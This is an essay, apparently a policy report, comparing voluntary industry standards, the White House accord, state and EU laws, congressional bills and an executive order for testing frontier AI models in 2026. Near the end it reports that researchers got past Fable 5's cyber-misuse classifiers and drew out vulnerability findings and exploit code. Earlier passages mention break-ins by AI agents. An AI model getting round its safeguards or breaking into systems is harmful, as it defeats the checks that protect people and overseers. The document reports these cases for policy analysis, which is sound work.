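4. It revises the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and eventually builds its own secret tests so that developers can't train their models to pass them.
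5. Once the process has proved reliable, frontier models must pass it before deployment in the United States.

The quarterly revisions are the strongest support for the case for speed. If the British estimate is right that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months in cyber, the body could revise its tests at least once before open-weight models matched a new closed capability, which a legislature could rarely do. Hassabis also separates learning how to test from making the test compulsory, so a bad early benchmark wouldn't immediately keep a safe model off the market. But while the scheme remains voluntary, a developer that expects to fail can decline to take part.

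There is a fair amount of agreement in the industry on outside testing. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark sees the plan as part of an emerging consensus that third parties with some connection to a regulator should test powerful systems. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, calls his company's own proposals "somewhat toothier". The difference, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), is that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants a federal agency that from its first day could block a release.

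The Trump administration took the industry-body model seriously too. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA three days after Hassabis published his plan. According to Fortune (2026), the new body would be overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to such organisations. The claim that the SEC is the only one seems too strong, since Google's electricity example operates under a different federal agency. But any agency would need statutory authority to let a private body bar companies from the market. The compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan would therefore very probably need legislation from Congress, which would bring some of the delay the plan is supposed to avoid.

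Industry funding creates another difficulty, because the companies that pay for the tests and help to develop them will also want to pass them. Hassabis would put independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, which should help, but they would still have to resist pressure from the organisations that provide most of the money.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that the administration had adopted that day for AI. The signatories, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them, were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company made four commitments:

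1. It will use internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. It will empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
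3. It will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess the controls as well.
4. It will designate an independent committee of its board to oversee this work, receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves. For now, the steps have no legal force. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and quotes Trump calling it "morally binding".

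Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the strongest case for the arrangement. A developer must show that its process for reducing risk is sound, and a specialist then checks that claim and may find a flaw before anyone gets hurt. Because the developer chooses the auditor, who needs no government license, the scheme avoids the usual delays and rigidity of licensing. If something goes wrong, the records should help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident or an unforeseen danger.

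The same freedom makes the results hard to compare. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord provides no common auditor or testing method. One company could choose a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both could report that they had kept their promise.

Londoño also argues that the accord has more force than its voluntary form suggests, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, could punish companies that break public promises. Before the accord, Mondaq's *Those AI Commitments From The Tech Companies Aren't* made the same argument about the pledges that seven AI companies made at the Biden White House in July 2023. A company may not have to promise anything, but it deceives consumers if it tells them it follows a standard and does not. The FTC has used this reasoning against companies that falsely claimed to follow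 Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

Current FTC policy leaves room for such a case. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes an agency that has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. Baker Botts reports that the FTC has also opened an investigation into several leading AI companies after a series of break-ins by AI agents. The investigation shows some willingness to act, but the break-ins came before the accord, so it does not yet test the accord's promises.

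Still, a deception case would be a fairly weak constraint. The FTC would have to show that a company's controls were not "robust", a word with no agreed test. For a first deceptive statement, it can usually order a company to stop but cannot fine it. The rule against deception also applies only to promises companies have made, so it does not bind those that never signed, and a cautious lawyer will advise the others to promise less, or to withdraw a commitment openly before breaking it.

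Londoño admits that last gap. A court might eventually treat the accord as the standard of care for the whole industry, including laboratories that did not sign, but he expects the necessary lawsuits to take time. He also objects that the accord leaves the government's powers undefined. Nobody has said which agency decides whether controls are adequate, or whether a clean audit protects a company from prosecution. An administration could then punish a company it disliked with little justification. The accord could therefore give too little protection to companies as well as to the public, which is unusual for a voluntary scheme.

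On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates, according to CNA, a Singaporean news service. The companies agreed to do three things by 31 December 2026: form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, but said only that they "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

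Setting up a working safety team and hiring an outside auditor within three months of signing would be quick compared with the 18 months that the SAFE AI Act would allow for most of its measures. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) observes that many developers already had internal safety teams, so the commitment to set one up may change little. The outside auditor and the board committee could matter more. But a company could hire its auditor a month before it had minimum standards for the auditor to check, and none of the deadlines requires a finished audit.

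Critics doubt that the companies will restrain themselves. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, told ABC News that self-regulation by large technology companies had been "a proven failure" (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). OpenAI is a signatory to the "constitution", but its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues that the world needs a legal framework in addition to voluntary commitments and company policies.

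Regular meetings between competitors also carry a legal risk. Antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a court could see an agreement to develop AI more slowly in much the same way. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that request more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits. Hassabis wants his standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown, but companies might be afraid to use it without some legal protection. A company can still slow down on its own, as OpenAI did when it paused some training in the summer.

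### Private verifiers with state recognition

California has tried a mixed approach, in which private organisations do the checking and the state registers or credentials them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, told CBS News that the industry could not "simply grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Senate Bill 813 adds a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations" that meet criteria set under the law.

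Neither law requires an AI company to undergo an audit as a condition of doing business, so the headline of that report goes too far. AB 1405 regulates the auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 1 January 2029 nobody in California may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An auditor must describe its procedures with reference to applicable standards, including those from ISO, and keep its reports for at least ten years. It may not review its own earlier work or take a job where a financial or other interest would reasonably seem to impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for what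 is being audited.

These rules reduce the problem of auditors depending on their clients but don't remove it, since the client still pays. They also make market sanctions more credible. An insurer that wants evidence of good controls can ask for a report from a registered auditor or a credentialed verifier without investigating the auditor first. The state can threaten the auditor's business by withholding registration or the credential, and the auditor can withhold a favourable report from the developer.

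A developer may volunteer for an audit because, according to Mondaq, it can help reduce the developer's legal liability for harm. It is difficult to decide how large that benefit should be. If it is too small, a developer with poor controls will skip the audit. But if a state granted immunity, it would remove the threat of lawsuits that makes insurers and shareholders care about safety, and an undemanding audit would become extremely valuable to developers.

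The timetable is slow for a method that people recommend for its speed. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) gives 1 January 2029 as the deadline for the register, more than two years after the signing. Newsom also seems to have found the timetable slow. Nine days after the signing, he issued an order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

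### When standards are slower than law

OpenAI supported both Californian bills, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. It objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. Those standards could take a long time to develop, as the European Union has found.

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Formal standards are supposed to turn these requirements into detailed specifications, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The EU later postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest, largely because the standards were not ready. The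 act itself took a little over three years to go from proposal to law, and the standards were on course to take about as long.

Standards are not always faster than regulation, but the delays mainly affect formal standards. CEN and CENELEC must seek consensus among national delegations, whereas a bank can change its contract terms without anyone else's agreement. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which covers the frontier developers, shows that a lighter process can be faster even under the same law, the AI Act. Independent experts began drafting the code in autumn 2024 and published it in July 2025, about two months late.

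Formal bodies, however, are slow partly because they consult people whom a quicker process would leave out. Londoño complains that smaller companies had no say in the White House accord, although its rules may eventually govern them. A few large developers can agree on a standard in weeks, but it will probably suit companies like them.

Slow standards are most harmful when a legal duty has to wait for them. A legislature can limit the damage by deciding in advance what applies if the standards are late. The AI Act allows the Commission to adopt its own specifications when the standards bodies fail to deliver, but the EU chose to postpone the duties instead.

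## The case for binding state regulation, and the view that it is reactive and incomplete

Supporters of binding law point out that companies can decline to join a voluntary scheme or leave it later. They argue that a statute binds companies that would never volunteer, protects careful developers from less careful competitors, forces companies to disclose information they would rather withhold, and can stop a release. Many sceptics agree that a law could do all of this in principle, but doubt that governments will write such laws in time or that the laws will cover the models that matter most.

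### Why a careful company might want a law

A numerical example illustrates the argument about competitors. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models and expect to earn $500 million each. Each can spend $100 million on a month of safety testing or skip it. If only one skips, it releases first and takes $200 million of the other's income. Untested models cause more accidents, and an accident at one company scares customers away from both, so each company that skips testing costs each of them an expected $150 million.

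| Invented profits, in $ million | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 400, B 400 | A 50, B 550 |
| A skips | A 550, B 50 | A 200, B 200 |

If B tests, A earns $550 million by skipping the tests and $400 million by testing. If B skips, A earns $200 million by skipping and $50 million by testing. Either way A is $150 million better off if it skips, and the same is true of B. So both skip and earn $200 million each, although both would have earned $400 million if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless, because a manager at A who wants to test knows that testing alone will cost the company $150 million and leave B's untested model on the market anyway.

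Suppose a legislature fines any company that skips testing. A fine of more than $150 million exceeds the gain from skipping, whatever the other company does. Both companies then test, nobody pays the fine, and each earns $200 million more than it did without the law. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law requiring testing that it wouldn't do voluntarily.

The fine has to be larger if the regulator misses some violations. If it catches one in four, a company that skips testing pays only a quarter of the fine on average, so the fine must exceed $600 million. If the regulator instead forbids the sale of untested models, a company gains nothing by skipping tests to finish first, because it cannot sell the model.

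The example leaves out that real companies compete repeatedly. A could test this year and threaten to stop if B cheats, which might keep both testing without a law. But A would have to know whether B had tested properly, and a new competitor could upset the arrangement.

If the law requires only A to test, A earns $50 million, which is less than it would earn with no law. A therefore has good reason to object to a rule that doesn't cover a foreign rival or a developer of open-weight models. The public still gains something because one of the two models has been tested.

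### Disclosure and the power to say no

Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the federal voluntary testing scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part. A legal duty to report removes that choice and gives the regulator information about several companies, so the regulator can compare them.

How well the duty works depends on its details. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, reviewed each provision of OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. Under the blueprint's transparency rules, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on how it had followed the framework, and decide what to redact from the report as a trade secret. A yearly audit would check whether the developer had followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests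 that the developer also file an unredacted copy with a regulator in confidence. That seems a simple fix, but it would be hard to achieve under a purely voluntary scheme, because somebody needs the authority to settle disputes over what the company may withhold from the public.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether the government should be able to block a model's release. OpenAI's blueprint would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the developer could proceed if the evaluator missed a deadline. The evaluation would therefore constrain a developer mainly through what it reveals. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Khan points out that OpenAI's requirement depends on how many evaluators the government can hire, because an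 understaffed agency will miss its deadlines and developers will release their models anyway.

### What the existing laws require

The EU's AI Act covers the most models and the most kinds of harm. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to models that pose what the act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test such a model by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can apply these duties to a smaller model that is capable enough. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model that poses systemic risk. A developer can sign the EU's code of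 practice to help show that it complies, but the duties still apply to a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025.

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Its powers began on 2 August 2026 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. For general-purpose models, the largest fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The better-known figure of 7% is for banned uses of AI. A company with $20 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to $600 million. In the invented example, a company facing a one-in-four chance of detection would be indifferent between testing and skipping the tests at exactly that fine.

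California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much lighter. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, and publish a report with each new frontier model. That report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and state how far it used outside evaluators, though the law does not require it to use any. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A developer in company A's position would pay that with little hesitation, so the law depends more on publicity and the damage to a company's reputation if it breaks its own published rules than on the fine.

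New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same pattern and takes effect in 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315, which legislators passed in May 2026, also requires incident reports. Unlike the California and New York laws, it makes developers hire an independent third party to check their work. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills had similar requirements, but the final texts did not, according to CSIS.

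These omissions support the sceptics. California's SB 1047, the most demanding American proposal, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS compared has that requirement. CSIS finds that only modest bills mirroring existing industry practice became law. So far, American state law mostly makes companies legally bound to keep their own promises. It also defines catastrophe narrowly, with thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

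In China, a provider must submit its service to a state security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before the public can use it. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, more than 700 large models had completed the process by the end of 2025, and products must display their filing numbers. The regulator can fine a provider, suspend its service or blacklist it. None of the American state laws gives officials a comparable power to hold back a launch.

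### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no comparable law by the end of November 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills that House committees had approved by mid-September, none of which had reached a full House vote.

The FRONTIER Act is one of the more developed proposals. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Larger companies would have heavier duties, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

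The bill's sponsors have since disagreed about how far it should pre-empt, or override, state laws. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state could then still require more frequent audits or faster reports. Her revision would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

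Industry groups prefer a single rulebook because each additional set of duties costs money to follow. But Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws immediately, while the federal evaluation methods, definitions and auditors were still years away. A developer would then have fewer enforceable duties than before Congress passed its safety law.

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were leading talks on a stronger measure. Their draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, though companies could challenge that decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays these terms from Reuters, whose sources were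 two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The senators had not yet published a text and were still discussing how much power to give the government. The draft would also override state AI laws.

Timing is another obstacle. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans hoped to pass Obernolte's summer bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The bill would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing models. From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. An exit poll quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

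But President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Winning that many is possible, since senators voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. However, it is much easier to unite legislators against a freeze than behind a particular list of duties for developers.

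### Why governments may act late and miss a lot

Sceptics see the difficulties in Congress as part of a general pattern. The people who build frontier models know the most about them, and a government usually learns about a dangerous ability when a company announces it or something goes wrong.

Khan's markup describes this gap in some detail. Governments have classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match, but they mostly lack access to unreleased models, the newest testing methods and staff who have built such systems. OpenAI's blueprint would regulate recursive self-improvement and loss of control, but there is no agreed way to measure either. CAISI would work out the methods later with the companies it is supposed to evaluate, and might end up measuring what those companies find convenient.

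Legislators also have little reason to act before a danger is visible. Preventing an accident that hasn't happened wins few votes, and other problems seem more pressing. The Trump administration opposed most regulation of frontier AI until April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because the model could find thousands of software flaws. CSIS dates the White House's interest in reviewing models before release to Anthropic's announcement of that restriction. Governments that react to one danger also tend to write rules only about that danger. The review that followed tests models for cyber capabilities but not for biological weapons.

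A law can take years to have any effect even after it passes. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents they must report.

A computation threshold fixed in a statute can also miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. Legislators like to define frontier models by training computation because a company can calculate it before training starts. But better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would need 7.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, so a developer could build an equally dangerous model below California's threshold of 10²⁶. Meanwhile, as hardware gets cheaper, companies will train many fairly ordinary models above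 the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

Regulators can update a definition faster than legislators can amend a statute, which is why the EU lets the Commission designate smaller models. In the United States, however, an agency that changes a binding rule generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and justify its decision. Khan defends this procedure because it gives the public a say and makes it harder for companies to influence the agency quietly. But the procedure also takes time, so the rules cannot change as quickly as the technology.

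Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, made an extreme version of this argument in August, when he said that a regulatory regime "would be obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Some rules, such as a list of forbidden benchmark scores, could go out of date within weeks, but a duty to report that a model has broken into somebody's computers stays useful however good the next model is.

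National borders also limit a state's reach. California can sue a company that does business there, and the EU can fine one that sells to Europeans, but neither has much power over an anonymous developer abroad who posts a modified model online. Strict control at home may even push users towards foreign models. OpenRouter is a service that directs customers' requests to different models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. They attribute part of China's progress to American attempts to withhold technology. But much of the rise in usage must have come before the June 2026 order that temporarily shut off Anthropic's best models. Low prices probably explain more of it, and OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users.

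### Control through crises

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the American state might take control of frontier AI without ever deciding to, because control may advance "less through legislation and more through ad hoc crisis response". In the pattern it describes, an incident reveals that nobody has clear authority over a model, and officials improvise with whatever powers they have, such as export controls or their influence as customers. The dispute then becomes an argument for giving them more authority before the next one.

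The article predicts that this will happen in stages. The government first asks for visibility through tests, reports and information about large computing clusters. It then attaches conditions to some releases and limits who may use certain models. Later it brings developers into classified work and decides who gets scarce chips and electricity. The companies stay private but come to resemble defence contractors. Outright nationalisation is a last resort if the earlier stages fail or a severe crisis occurs.

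Four kinds of event could speed up state regulation: a model with an unmistakably dangerous ability, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. In each case, the state would be reacting to something that had already happened. In the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised a procedure. The Cairo Review treats who was entitled to decide as a more important question than whether the officials were right about the model.

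This kind of control can be fast and forceful, which complicates the claim that states always act late. It is also unpredictable. Developers cannot prepare for an order if they cannot tell which ability will trigger it, and customers abroad cannot know whether a service will still work next month. The Cairo Review predicts that each extension of discretionary power will make open models more attractive, especially Chinese ones. If so, the state would gain control over closed developers as their market share shrank.

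The account is partly a forecast. An incident does not have to lead to a permanent power, and officials can back down, as they did over Fable 5. But the account does explain why a government that refuses to legislate may still intervene, with less warning and fewer legal safeguards than a statute would have provided. The usual contrast between regulation and no regulation leaves out this possibility.

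### Executive Order 14409 and the open-weight exemption

The American testing scheme has most of these weaknesses. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that a nearly identical version was ready in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed it after inviting AI executives. The main change was a shorter government review. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, some people in the industry wanted 14, and the final order allowed 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). None of these figures seems to have come from a published estimate of how long a good test takes.

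The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure:

1. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, determines which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
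3. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. The government could therefore see a model earlier than many descriptions of the order suggest. But the developer decides whether to take part, and the order bars using this section to require a licence or approval. The Congressional Research Service adds that 30 days might be too short to find the risks, that the order provides no new money, and that a central store of sensitive information about models would attract spies.

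The order left the definition of a covered model and the details of the scheme to a framework due within 60 days. Officials finished it on time or nearly so, and one confirmed on 3 August that it was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. They had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The Cairo Review likewise cites reports that executives now think the government expects early access to their models, even though the order describes access as voluntary. If the executives are right, the scheme is stronger than it looks, but outsiders cannot check how officials use it.

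The exemption for open-weight models comes from this framework; the order doesn't mention open weights. Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that the vetting would cover the best products of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Hess describes the exemption as covering models made by US companies. The Straits Times reports that officials told American companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models would also be exempt. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources or secondhand reports, but they agree that a US company releasing an open-weight model would not have to submit it even to a voluntary test.

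This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from a safety point of view. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Government testers can download a published model like anybody else, but by then they can only learn what has already spread.

The administration does have a case for testing closed models first. Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, so these tests should give some warning of what open models will be able to do several months later. Moonshot would probably not give Kimi K3 to American intelligence officials a month before publishing it, and a test that only American open-weight developers faced would put them at a disadvantage. Cairncross also said the administration wanted to support American open models.

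These points are a better argument for a lighter test for most open-weight models than for exempting all of them. Although open-weight models lag behind closed ones, an American company could still publish one as capable as the closed models that the framework covers. The exemption matters less while the scheme is voluntary, because any developer can refuse testing. If Congress made testing compulsory but kept the exemption, a company could avoid the test by publishing its model's weights, so the law would encourage the only kind of release that can't be undone.

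### Relying on markets or preparing the state

People who agree that governments are slow and badly informed draw opposite conclusions about regulation. Cairncross wants a flexible arrangement in which companies and officials share information without binding rules. On this view, developers understand their models and can change their safeguards overnight, so a government that tries to direct them will mostly get in the way. The White House applied the same view to the states. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, written by a Republican, had cleared a House committee without opposition but then died in the Senate.

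Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, start from much the same uncertainty and want the state to prepare earlier. They accept that a government acting now could write bad rules or stifle useful work, and that companies have good reasons to avoid a catastrophe. But competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety, and markets handle risks to national security or democracy poorly. Building a competent regulator takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably have to act without one.

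Winter and Bullock propose that governments build the ability to regulate before deciding how much regulation is necessary. Governments would require reports from frontier developers, protect whistleblowers, hire people who can test models, share information with allies and give agencies definitions that they can update. Winter and Bullock expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost and companies to be little affected. Some of the money spent on salaries will have been wasted if AI turns out to be less dangerous than feared, but officials will at least know whom to contact and what to measure if it turns out to be more dangerous.

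The disagreement depends on whether the government's ignorance is permanent. A well-funded agency should do much better if officials know little because they have lacked money and access, but if models change too quickly for any public body to follow, a larger agency will only produce outdated advice at greater expense. CAISI's testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are some evidence for the first explanation, since they show that developers will give government testers access. However, the agreements are voluntary, and a company could end its cooperation after an unwelcome result.

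A state with more capacity may also use it for purposes that have little to do with safety. Earlier in 2026 the Department of War clashed with Anthropic because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An agency that can delay a release could use that power to pressure a company in a similar dispute. This risk is a reason to define the agency's powers by statute and let companies challenge its decisions in court, as the Senate draft would.

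Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, suggests a gradual route from voluntary rules to binding ones and compares two earlier attempts. One was a voluntary cybersecurity framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, published in 2014. Government auditors began using its categories in 2016, and in 2017 President Trump required federal agencies to adopt it. Agencies that implemented it poorly risked their technology budgets. Contractors followed because they wanted government business, and several states later gave companies that met such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

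The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, by contrast, never became binding. It began in 2012 as voluntary principles, and in 2015 officials drafted a law to make them enforceable. Industry called the draft excessive, consumer groups found it full of loopholes, and no member of Congress introduced it. Liu thinks the difference was leverage. The government could withhold money from its own agencies and contractors, but it was not an important customer of the companies whose use of personal data it wanted to change.

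By that reasoning, the government could make testing a condition of its contracts with AI developers without a new law. This would reach companies that want federal business but do little about the others. The cybersecurity framework is still voluntary for most private infrastructure more than a decade after its publication, so purchasing power is at best a partial substitute for legislation.

### What China's reviews show

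Graylin and Rosenwasser reject the argument, common among American opponents of regulation, that binding rules in the United States would let an unregulated China pull ahead. They write that China has regulated AI since 2021, starting with recommendation algorithms, then synthetic media, then generative AI. Chinese developers have to pass a review before they launch a public service, and they have still come close to the frontier. Europe has few frontier companies, but Graylin and Rosenwasser attribute this partly to a shortage of venture capital and not to regulation alone.

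They also mention that Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, even though these were better than the domestic alternatives. They argue that a country that wanted the most capable models as quickly as possible would have bought the better chips. But China may equally have wanted to avoid depending on an American supplier in a longer race, so the decision is weak evidence of how cautious its leaders are.

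China's record is good evidence that a government can review models before deployment without stopping the industry, but much weaker evidence that the reviews make frontier models safe. More than 700 completed filings show that the system can process many models, but not how many it rejected or improved. The assessments also concentrate on what a service tells the Chinese public, including about politics, rather than on whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems.

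The filing duty also has gaps. It applies to services offered to the public in China, so a company can develop and use a model internally without filing it. It also does not cover the use of published weights abroad. An American start-up that downloads a Chinese model, removes its safeguards and offers it to American customers does not have to file anything with Chinese regulators.

China's method would be hard to copy. The Cairo Review describes a state that steers private companies through computing power, public contracts, standards and informal guidance, and rarely needs to take formal control. Too much steering could drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs the companies depend on. An American regulator would have fewer of these tools and would have to defend its decisions in court, so it would need clearer legal powers than its Chinese counterpart to achieve the same delay.

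## Who acted first in 2026

In 2026, several developers withdrew a model, paused training or held back a release, on dates that are now public. Those dates allow a rough count of the days between company and government action, which people who say that companies or markets move faster than governments rarely give. The most forceful of these changes began with a government order, issued ten days after President Trump set up a voluntary testing scheme.

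### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch.

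Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models, got round the safeguards on Fable 5. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, telling it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

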